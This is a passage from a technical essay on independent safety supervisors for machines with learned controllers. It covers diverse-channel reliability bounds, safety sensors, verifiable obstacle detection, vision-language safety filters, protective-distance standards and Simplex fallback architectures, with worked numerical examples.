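P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for the average over demands, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty varies between them. The first term, (E[θ])², is what simple multiplication gives. The variance is never negative and is zero only if all demands are equally hard.

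The second term can easily be much larger than the first. Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard, and that each program fails on 10 per cent of those and never on the rest. Both programs then fail on 1 in 100 of the hard demands, which is 1 in 10,000 of all demands. That is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates of 1 in 1,000. If the first program fails, the demand must be hard, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

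In the model, voting also does harm when more than half of programs would get a particular demand wrong. If 60 per cent would, the majority of three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time.

A controller and its supervisor usually work in different ways, so the demands that are hard for one may not be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to such cases in 1989. In their version, the probability that both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities, plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which measures how far the same demands are hard for both. This covariance can be negative, so two different systems can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

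On the warehouse robot, workers in dark clothes might be hard for the neural network to detect, and glass doors hard for the laser scanner. Suppose that each system's hard scenes make up 1 per cent of all scenes, and that it fails on 10 per cent of them and on no others. If the two sets of hard scenes don't overlap, the network and scanner never fail together. If a tenth of each set is shared, perhaps because thick dust affects both, they fail together in 1 scene in 100,000. That is ten times the rate found by multiplying their separate failure rates. Engineers rarely know the overlap, so the formula is more useful for explaining the danger than for predicting the rate.

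### Duplicated hardware

For two identical pieces of hardware, engineers often use a cruder model with a single number for everything shared. The beta factor, β, is the share of a unit's dangerous failures whose cause also disables its twin. If each unit fails on a demand with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose the robot has two identical relays, either of which can cut the drive power, and each fails to do so on 1 demand in 1,000. With β at 5 per cent, shared causes such as damp or a bad production batch disable both relays on 50 demands in a million. Both fail independently on about 0.9 demands in a million, so shared causes account for 98 per cent of the cases where both fail.

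A third relay of the same type would remove most of that 0.9 and none of the 50. Making each relay ten times more reliable would reduce the total only about tenfold if β stayed the same, compared with a hundredfold if the relays failed independently. Reducing β, for example by using a second relay of a different type and manufacturer, may therefore be a better use of money.

Engineers commonly use values of β between 1 and 10 per cent for hardware, based on failure records and on how well a design separates the two units. β is much higher for design faults in software, and it reaches 100 per cent when both units run copies of the same program, because the copies fail on the same inputs.

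### Sizewell B and the possibly perfect channel

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor.

The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Its original target was no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that a later study found 1 in 1,000 tolerable, and the nuclear inspectorate accepted that figure. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software.

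Nobody could plausibly claim that 100,000 lines of code contained no mistakes, but such a claim might be reasonable for the secondary system. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a different kind of probability for each system, which they call a channel. For the complex channel A, they use pA, the chance that it fails on a demand. For the simple channel B, they use pB, the chance that its design contains any fault that could ever make it fail when needed. They call channel B perfect if it has no such fault. They leave out random hardware breakdowns, which engineers can add separately.

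The reactor is unprotected only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so a joint failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The two sides may differ, because an imperfect B might still work on this particular demand. Littlewood and Rushby ignore that possibility and assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The right-hand side can then be split in the usual way:

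P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

If both probabilities are known, learning that B has a fault somewhere in its design says nothing about whether A will fail on the demand that has just arrived. The first factor is therefore just pA, which gives

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this step with two urns. The first holds a ball for every possible demand, and a ball is black if A fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for every program that B's developers might have produced, and a ball is black if that program is imperfect. Drawing a black ball from the first urn does not change the chance of drawing one from the second.

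The two channels' failures on a demand can't be treated as independent, because both channels receive the same demand and a hard one may cause both to fail. Whether channel B is imperfect doesn't depend on the demand, because its design either contains a fault or does not.

Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term, C, for causes common to both channels, including misunderstood requirements. If C is 1 in 100,000, A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Improving the figures for A and B to 1 in 10,000 each would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000 because of C. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming no less than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause failure.

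### From shutdown systems to supervisors

A shutdown system acts only on demand, but a robot's supervisor monitors a controller that runs all the time, so Littlewood and Rushby adapt the argument to failure rates. In a short interval, a dangerous failure goes uncorrected only if the controller fails and the supervisor misses it. A supervisor that misses a failure is by definition imperfect. By the same reasoning as before, the rate of such events is at most the controller's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the supervisor is imperfect.

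Anything that both depend on needs its own term, so the full bound is

missed-failure rate ≤ M1 + FA × PB1

M1 is the rate of missed failures from shared elements, and FA is the rate of the controller's other dangerous failures. PB1 is the probability that the supervisor has a fault that could make it miss a dangerous failure. Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for false interventions.

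Suppose the warehouse robot's network makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million hours of driving, and the chance that the supervisor is imperfect is 1 in 1,000, which Littlewood and Rushby consider a modest claim for a simple monitor. The table compares three designs in a fleet that drives 400,000 hours a year. The shares in the second column are invented for illustration.

| Design | Share of errors from shared elements | M1, per million hours | FA × PB1, per million hours | Most missed failures expected per year in the fleet |
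|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor with its own scanner, processor and brake wiring | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Same, but with some shared wiring and power | 1% | 10 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Check that uses the network's own camera, features and processor | 90% | 900 | 0.1 | 360 |

Without a supervisor, the fleet would have 400 dangerous errors a year. The separate supervisor reduces this to less than one every two years, while the check that shares nearly everything with the controller prevents only about a tenth of the 400. Perfecting that check's logic would lower the yearly total from 360.04 to 360. In the middle row, shared elements cause one error in a hundred, but they still cause ten times as many missed errors as the supervisor's own faults do.

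The 0.44 in the first row is a weighted average of two very different outcomes. With a probability of 0.999, the supervisor has no relevant fault, and the fleet has 0.04 missed failures a year, all from the shared elements. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the supervisor does have such a fault, and the fleet then has 400 missed failures a year under the bound's assumption that the supervisor catches nothing. Buying more robots does not spread this risk, because they all run the same supervisor program.

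M1 is also hard to measure. Showing by testing alone that it is below 0.1 per million hours would take about 30 million hours without such a failure. Engineers therefore have to estimate it by tracing what the two systems share. In a poorly separated design, this estimate determines almost the whole result.

A value for PB1 is easier to justify if the supervisor is simple. Littlewood and Rushby would accept evidence such as a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests with no failures. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. The robot's small program, with its 10,000 possible distance readings, is a good candidate for this kind of evidence.

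A learned failure detector cannot support a claim of perfection. One observed failure disproves such a claim, and FIPER, the detector described earlier, missed some failures at every setting. Its PB1 is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than it would be with no supervisor. FIPER does catch most failures, but to include that benefit in the calculation, a developer needs to know how often FIPER fails on the same scenes as the controller, which brings back the problem of covariance.

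### Uncertainty about the estimates

The derivation treats pA and pB as known, but assessors have only estimates, and the estimates may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing might also doubt that B's developers understood the task. The term C was meant to account for such doubts, but this mixes them with real common causes.

In 2013, Littlewood and Povyakalo published a method that needs no assumption about how the two estimates are linked. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that the chance that B is imperfect is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be 85 per cent confident that both fail together on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. This leaves a 15 per cent doubt, and the method sets no limit on how often both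 might fail in that case.

Zhao and colleagues address another difficulty, which is that no amount of testing can distinguish a perfect program from one that fails extremely rarely. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless series of successful tests does not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below a small limit ε. The bound becomes

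P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

where pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. For a reactor that needs its protection system about 100 times in 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which would give a 99 per cent chance of no failures in that time.

This weaker claim is easier to support by testing, but it also gives a weaker bound. If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the original formula gives 1 in 100,000. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the new formula gives about 11 in 100,000, nearly all from ε. To get close to the original result, ε would have to be about 1 in a million, and showing that would require far more testing.

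### When the requirement is wrong

Each of these calculations depends on a correct account of what the supervisor should prevent. If the controller and supervisor follow the same mistaken requirement, they can fail together even if their code has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate this with an incident involving an Airbus A340 on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005.

Two of the aircraft's four engines lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the one the system rated healthier was in charge. That computer generated the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them to the pumps.

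A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the computer that managed cockpit warnings ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer had better information. Both the fuel control and the warning depended on the same rule for judging whether a fuel computer was healthy, and that rule was wrong. The investigators recommended, among other things, letting the separate device trigger the warning at any time.

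The opposite error occurred on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the main flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover. It had worked as specified, so a proof that its program was correct would not have prevented the reset.

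Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a supervisor should check conditions taken directly from the machine's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe, instead of copying the controller's detailed requirements. On the A340, they would have had the supervisor monitor how fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem long before the engines ran short of fuel.

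## What the supervisor senses

A supervisor can act only on what it measures, and its sensors are where it most easily loses its independence.

### Simple safety sensors

Factories and warehouses use safety-rated sensors. An independent body has certified that such a sensor detects objects of a stated size within a stated time, and that it stops the machine if it finds a fault in itself.

A safety laser scanner uses a spinning mirror to sweep pulses of light across its surroundings, and times their reflections to find the nearest object in each direction. Engineers define fixed zones around the machine, such as the warehouse robot's limits at 4 and 2 metres, and any object inside a zone triggers that zone's response. On a mobile robot, the scanner usually measures along a single horizontal plane, perhaps 20 centimetres above the floor. It detects a worker's shins, even in black trousers,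 but misses anything entirely above or below the plane, such as a raised forklift fork or a hand on the floor. It can also miss a glass door, because most of the light passes through.

Encoders measure how far a wheel or joint has turned, which gives the supervisor the machine's speed. Many mobile robots use this speed to switch between zones, since a robot at half speed needs a quarter of the braking distance. But if the wheels lock on an oily floor, the encoders show zero speed while the robot is still sliding.

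A light curtain is a row of parallel infrared beams, often across an opening in a fence. It stops the machine when something blocks a beam, and closely spaced beams can detect a finger. Like the early robot fences, it may not detect a person already inside.

Force limits work only after contact. A robot arm can measure the load on its joints and stop when the load is higher than the movement should need. This may be enough for a slow, light arm with rounded edges, but it is no use for a blade, which can cut with very little force, or for a heavy shelf carrier that cannot stop quickly.

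The sensors also fail differently. A light curtain stops the machine when light doesn't reach its receiver, so a dead lamp has the same effect as a blocked beam. A laser scanner detects obstacles by the light they reflect, so a dead laser would give the same reading as an empty aisle. Safety scanners therefore have to test themselves, for example by repeatedly measuring a built-in target at a known distance.

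### Detecting obstacles without recognising them

None of these sensors can tell a person from a pallet, which is acceptable in a warehouse where the robot can stop for either. A car on a public road encounters slopes, kerbs, overhead signs and shadows, and a fixed zone would stop it constantly. Telling real obstacles from harmless objects seems to need a learned model, which would bring the weaknesses of such models into the supervisor.

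*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) argues that avoiding a collision takes much less information than driving does. A car that stays out of every occupied part of the road hits nothing, even if it can't tell a cyclist from a skip. Engineers do need a firm limit on how much the detector can overestimate the distance to an obstacle, because that error makes every calculation of stopping distance wrong. Underestimating the distance only makes the car brake more than it needs to.

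The same group built a supervisor on this idea. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes of partly or fully automated cars with public investigation reports. In each case, the car's system had failed to detect or had disregarded what it hit: a truck, a semi-trailer, a roadside crash cushion and a pedestrian. Perception Simplex therefore runs a simple geometric obstacle detector beside the neural one and brakes if the neural detector has missed something the car might hit.

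The geometric detector uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures in many directions and at many heights. At each step of its rotation, a stack of lasers produces a column of points, starting on the road near the car and moving outwards. The program calculates the slope from each point to the next, which is zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on the back of a truck. When the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the program marks the rest of the column as an obstacle. A shadow has no height, so it does not change the slope.

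The program provably detects any upright obstacle that two neighbouring lasers hit. The slope is zero on the road in front of the obstacle and 90 degrees between the two points on its surface. The only slope in between is from the last point on the road to the first on the obstacle, so the slope rises from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps. At least one step must be 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. If only one laser hits the obstacle, detection also depends on the obstacle's height and distance. With the lidar on one test car from the robotaxi company Waymo, detection was guaranteed for any upright obstacle at least half a metre tall within 75 metres.

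The proof has several conditions:

- The laser light must come back, which rules out thick fog and surfaces that are extremely dark, mirror-like or transparent.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres.
- At least one laser must hit the road in front of the obstacle. This excludes anything within about 7 metres of the Waymo car, where lower sensors would have to take over.
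- The obstacle's surface must be steeper than the 10-degree threshold.

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full program then filters out noise and groups the points into objects, and an error in either step could still remove a real obstacle.

### From detection range to safe speed

Once engineers know how far away the detector is certain to find an obstacle, they can calculate the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

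v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the longest delay before braking begins, and D is the distance available for stopping. In Bansal and colleagues' simulations, the lidar had a range of 100 metres but was guaranteed to detect something as low as the back of a saloon car only out to about 21 metres. With strong brakes and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the speed limit was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. The supervisor's computations took up to about 48 milliseconds in their tests, but using that figure lowers the limit only to 17.4 metres per second.

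Weather has a much larger effect. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the range would be 10 metres and the safe speed would fall to about 12 metres per second. In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre and the lasers would not reach the road, so the supervisor could not guarantee safety at any speed.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on recordings from 16 Waymo drives in clear weather. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison counted 163 as missed. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had detected but split into two boxes, which left no real misses. Many of the 7,565 obstacles were the same vehicles in successive frames. Even if all of them had been independent tests, the result would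 show only that the miss rate is probably below 1 in 2,500.

In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of them, the vehicle was deleted from the neural detector's output. Below the speed limit, the supervised car did as well as one that braked from the first moment, although neither could stop in time if it started too close to the vehicle. Above the limit, the supervised car had more collisions.

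The guarantee covers obstacles that are standing still or moving away, but not a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also covers only what the neural detector misses. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the neural detector finds it, the supervisor releases the brakes and leaves the decision to the main system, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues argue that hitting the deer may avoid a worse collision with another car, and that the supervisor cannot judge which is better. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the supervisor's detector to air taxis, but only for obstacles too large to fit between the laser beams.

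### Borrowing information from the neural network

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a parked car that is not in the way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the supervisor use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. When the network misses an obstacle, the supervisor brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle if it is in the next lane, and ignores it if it is further to the side.

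When the main system proposes an unsafe movement, the supervisor sends back the position of the missed obstacle and a request for a new plan. The supervisor accepts the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes the machine if it does not.

Safety standards usually forbid a supervisor from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection is an exception because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's result. They prove that when the lanes are detected correctly, a missed obstacle is no more dangerous than under Perception Simplex. They say that incorrect lane detection endangers the car anyway, as broken brakes would.

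The difficulty is what happens when both are wrong. Let f1 be the chance that a lane error by itself leads to a dangerous command, f2 the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f3 the chance that the lane error also misleads the supervisor. If the network gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong, the chance of a dangerous command is

- f1 with Perception Simplex,
- f1 + f2f3 − f1f2f3 with Synergistic Simplex,
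- f1 + f2 − f1f2 with no supervisor.

With invented values of 0.1 for f1, 0.9 for f2 and 0.5 for f3, these come to 10, about 50 and 91 per cent. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on values they did not measure and on how often the two errors occur together. In their test system, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so an error in its early layers could affect both. For this reason they forbid the supervisor to use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, but their definition of independence does not rule out a common source behind the two outputs. Any joint errors from that source would add to the shared-element term M1.

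Their experiments assumed correct lanes and working sensors, so they could not reveal this problem. With an undetected obstacle in the car's lane, the unsupervised network crashed in all ten runs, while neither supervised version crashed. No version crashed when the obstacle was in the next lane, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven. In a separate simulator, sending missed obstacles to the planner let the car pass them in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping. The gain in usefulness is substantial, though the samples are small and no single car had both links.

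### AEGIS and its remaining collisions

Robot arms pose an additional problem, because they have to touch some objects and avoid others. A supervisor that kept the gripper away from everything would prevent it from picking anything up, so someone or something has to identify which objects are obstacles.

AEGIS, the filter that *VLSA* presents, uses learned models to find the obstacle. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A second learned model locates that object in the image. Depth cameras then measure it from two sides, and the program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the measured points and represents the gripper as another ellipsoid. At every step, a mathematical rule changes the controller's movement as little as needed to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

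To test AEGIS, its developers created SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated runs in which an object such as a wine bottle or milk carton stands near the target or in the arm's path. Any movement of that object counts as a collision. The *VLSA* project page reports that AEGIS avoided collisions in 77.85 per cent of runs, compared with 18.69 per cent for the same controller without it. The arm also completed 68 per cent of tasks instead of 51, partly because it knocked things onto its target less often.

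That still leaves collisions in about 350 of the 1,600 runs, even though AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the learned models have found the right object and that the ellipsoids fully enclose it and the gripper. *VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions to cases where these assumptions fail or where the proof does not apply:

- The vision-language model names the wrong object.
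- The second model finds the wrong part of the image.
- The program throws away too much of the object. To remove noise, it discards the fifth of the points that lie farthest from the centre, whether or not they are noise, and part of the real object may then stick out of its ellipsoid.
- Another part of the arm hits the object, since the rule covers only the gripper.

*VLSA* does not count how many collisions each of these caused, but its results for individual tasks support the view that the distance rule is not to blame. In four of the 32 scenarios, AEGIS avoided every collision. In the worst, where the arm had to pick up a chocolate pudding with an obstacle close by, it avoided only 32 per cent, although the arm completed the task 92 per cent of the time. The rule was the same in every scenario, and only the scene differed. In the runs that *VLSA* plots, the calculated distance between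 the ellipsoids never fell below zero, but a collision can still happen if the ellipsoids do not match the real objects.

AEGIS therefore replaces one learned judgement with others. Its vision-language model is separate from the controller, which is an advantage, but both receive the same instruction and an image from the same camera, so they may well misread the same scene. The experiments were also easier than real work because the gripper could not rotate and the obstacles did not move.

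### Taking the target from the controller's attention

Because AEGIS identifies the obstacle only once, its information is out of date once something moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, KNOWS, which identifies the arm's target at every step and treats all other detected objects as obstacles.

KNOWS identifies the target using attention weights from inside the controller. A vision-language-action model divides each image into patches, and its attention heads calculate how much weight each patch gets in later calculations. Park and colleagues found one head that reliably gave the most weight to the object the arm was about to approach. KNOWS adds up this weight for each object over several recent images and divides it by the object's size in the image, so that large objects don't score highest just because they cover more patches.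 If one object scores clearly higher than the others, KNOWS removes it from the list of obstacles. Otherwise, every object stays on the list.

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO and added obstacles that moved for 1.5 seconds during the task. They compared it with a filter that, like AEGIS, kept using the obstacle's starting position, but got that position from the simulator, without error. The table shows the share of runs with a collision, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

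| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing near the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Standing in the arm's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

KNOWS prevented most of the collisions with moving obstacles that the fixed filter allowed, but its collision rate with stationary obstacles was about 7 percentage points higher. The gap was widest on long tasks with an obstacle in the path, where the rate was 39.5 per cent for KNOWS and 14 per cent for the fixed filter. Reading the attention took only 0.8 milliseconds, but the whole filter took 49.3 milliseconds on average, which leaves almost no room for a slow step because the robot needs a new command every 50 milliseconds.

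KNOWS can catch a common type of error, in which the controller reaches for the right object but takes a path through another, even if the other object has moved since the start. If the controller reaches for the wrong object, however, the filter is likely to fail too. Suppose a robot should pick up a cup but mistakes a glass vase for it. This mistake sends the gripper towards the vase. It also draws the attention to the vase, so KNOWS takes the vase off the list of obstacles and no longer protects it.

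Another result from Park and colleagues suggests this concern is real. They recorded the attention in 80 runs of long tasks without using it for the filter. Attention on the correct target early in a run predicted success well, ranking a successful run above a failed one 89 per cent of the time. The filter's information about the target therefore tends to be worst in the runs where the controller goes wrong. If the attention is spread out, the filter rightly becomes more cautious. If it is concentrated on the wrong object, nothing in the filter corrects the error.

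KNOWS also has limitations unrelated to attention. It fits its ellipsoids at the start of a run, so it has none for a hand that reaches in later. Like AEGIS, it protects only against collisions with the gripper and depends on a learned model to outline objects. Park and colleagues describe their version of the distance rule as a practical margin, not a formal guarantee.

### When independence is only partial

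A designer who cannot fully separate the supervisor's sensing from the controller's can still reduce the number of errors the two share, though each way of doing so has drawbacks.

Two laser scanners of different makes both miss a glass door, because light passes through it. An ultrasonic sensor detects the glass but may miss a person in thick, soft clothing, which absorbs sound. A laser scanner and an ultrasonic sensor cover each other's gaps if either can stop the robot, but this also increases needless stops. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of people, independently of the other, and causes one needless stop a day. If either can stop the robot, it misses only 1 person in 10,000 but makes two needless stops a day. If both must agree, needless stops become rare, but the robot misses almost 2 per cent of people. Different sensors also cost more to buy, align and maintain, and thick dust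 may still affect several of them at once.

A supervisor can cross-check one sensor against another. For example, a motion sensor on a robot's chassis can reveal that the robot is sliding when its wheel encoders read zero. But a disagreement does not show which reading is wrong, so the robot has to stop either way, and each extra sensor is another part that can break and cause a stop. A cross-check also misses errors that affect both readings in the same way.

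A supervisor can treat space it cannot see as occupied. At a blind corner, it can assume that somebody is standing just out of view. If that person could appear half a metre ahead, a warehouse robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds must slow from 2 metres per second to about 1.2 to be able to stop in time. The robot has to slow down at every blind corner, even though there is almost always nobody there. The supervisor can treat missing measurements the same way. A laser beam pointed at the floor should always reflect back, so the supervisor can treat a missing reflection as an obstacle, but it will then also stop for puddles that reflect the beam away.

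**Restricting where the machine works.** A warehouse operator can cover glass doors with opaque film, keep the robot off ramps and ban raised forks from its aisles. A car can drive only at speeds at which its detector is reliable and stay parked in fog. This is often the cheapest solution because it needs no new sensors, but the machine does less work, and someone has to check that the restrictions still hold. A car restricted to clear air has to measure visibility, and if it overestimates it, the supervisor can allow a speed from which the car cannot stop in time.

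## How the supervisor decides to intervene

A supervisor also needs a rule for when to act on its measurements. If a machine is safe when stationary, the simplest rule is to start braking while there is still room to stop.

### The protective distance

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 2 metres per second when a worker walks straight towards it. The scanner, program and brakes take 0.15 seconds to react, and the robot then slows at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.3 metres before the brakes act and another metre while braking, so it stops after 1.3 metres and 1.15 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.84 metres. The supervisor must therefore act while the two are at least 3.14 metres apart, plus a margin.

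The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the international standard on how far protective devices must be from a hazard. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), added a calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the formula:

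S = (K × T) + SM + DDS + Z

K is the person's speed, T is the total time until the machine stops, and SM is the distance the machine moves in that time. For the warehouse robot, K × T is 1.84 metres and SM is 1.3 metres. The other two terms, DDS and Z, are the margin. DDS allows for people's reach, since an outstretched hand can be well ahead of the shins that the scanner detects. Z covers things like measurement errors and weakening brakes.

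The distance depends strongly on the robot's speed:

| Robot's speed | Robot travels | Person walks | Distance needed, without margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.30 m | 1.84 m | 3.14 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.40 m | 1.04 m | 1.44 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.14 m | 0.64 m | 0.78 m |

The robot's original rule was to slow to 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres and stop at 2 metres. If it only began braking from full speed at 2 metres, it would stop too late for someone walking towards it. The 4-metre limit prevents this because the robot is already braking when the gap shrinks to 2 metres. If it brakes as hard for the speed limit as for a stop, it comes to rest with 0.86 metres to spare. When someone steps out from behind a rack 3 metres ahead, however, the robot cannot start braking at 4 metres.

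A walking speed of 1.6 metres per second also leaves out people who are running, jumping or falling, who are among those most at risk. The previous edition of the standard, *ISO 13855:2010*, did not consider these movements, according to CSA Group's summary.

### Switching to a fallback controller

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a balancing robot falls over if its motors switch off. Machines that cannot stop safely need a simple, checked fallback controller. In this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, a switching rule hands control to the fallback when the main controller could lead the machine into danger.

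*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the switching rule does not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can therefore replace or retrain a neural network without verifying the supervisor again. The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 went into a dive. A supervisor called Auto GCAS predicted that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the terrain.

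The supervisor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The formula given earlier for a car's safe speed also applies to the warehouse robot. At half a metre from a rack, the robot's limit is 1.41 metres per second, even if its brakes react instantly. A rule that waited for the robot to touch the rack, or come within a few centimetres of it, would usually switch too late.

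The rule should check both where the machine is now and where the next command would take it, because one bad command can move a fast machine from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check.

Switching too early is also a problem, because it interrupts the main controller when nothing is wrong. For Auto GCAS, engineers asked test pilots in 1995 to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these flights, the engineers concluded that the system would not bother an alert pilot if it waited until 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up.

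### Finding the recoverable region

The set of states from which the fallback can recover depends on what the fallback can do. A fallback that can steer and brake can avoid some collisions that braking alone cannot. For most machines, no simple formula gives the exact set, so engineers look for a smaller region that certainly lies inside it.

One method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls as long as the fallback is in control. It works somewhat like the energy of a pendulum that friction is slowing down. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a weight hangs on a spring with a damper, and its position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1. The spring and damper act as the fallback and give the weight an acceleration of −x − v. The function is

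V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Under the fallback, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², so it never increases. If V starts below 1, it stays below 1, which keeps x within 0.92 of zero and v within 0.96. The weight therefore stays within its limits.

The region excludes some safe states. For example, if x is 0.95 and v is −0.5, V is about 1.26 and the supervisor switches, although the weight is already moving back towards the middle and would stay within its limits. For complicated machines, a suitable function can be very hard to find, and the region it gives may be much smaller than the true safe region.

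Reachability analysis calculates all the states the machine could reach from its present one. Suppose the warehouse robot's speed is between 1.95 and 2.05 metres per second and its braking is between 1.8 and 2.2 metres per second squared. It will then stop after 1.16 to 1.47 metres, so the supervisor must switch before an obstacle is within 1.47 metres.

Engineers can compute the region in advance, or the supervisor can predict the machine's motion while it runs. Prediction handles a changing scene better, because the supervisor only has to update its model of the surroundings. But predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go, and a program that checks only certain moments can miss a brief violation between them. Many designs combine the two methods. The supervisor looks a few seconds ahead and checks that the fallback ends in a small region that engineers have already shown to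 be safe, for example with the machine stopped away from traffic.

### Checking the fallback at run time

The original Simplex architecture requires a fallback that engineers have proved safe beforehand. This can be difficult when many machines share a space. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement by checking each fallback plan before the machine needs it. The supervisor repeats these steps:

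1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state where the machine can remain safely.
3. A checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the checker stores it and the machine carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the last plan stored.

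A short proof shows that the machine always has a safe plan, even if the main controller and the fallback both produce nonsense. The machine starts with a safe plan. Carrying out one step leaves the rest of the plan safe, and the checker replaces the plan only with another safe one. The proof assumes that the checker is correct and that the model of the machine is accurate.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft and no checker, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the checker, which had a limit of 1,500 feet, all three stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet when the checker was added, so the checker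 also allowed more direct routes.

With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. The simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the checker's model predicted, so a margin of half a foot was enough, but real aircraft would need a larger margin to allow for wind and modelling errors. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, allowing for small random disturbances took only about 2 milliseconds per check.

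The aircraft model was slower, running at 55 times real time for one aircraft. Simulating 15 aircraft in turn would allow about 7 seconds of prediction in the 2 seconds between decisions, whereas crossing the circle took nearly two minutes. A real system would need faster code or several processors to avoid falling back on stored plans too often.

### Returning control without flickering

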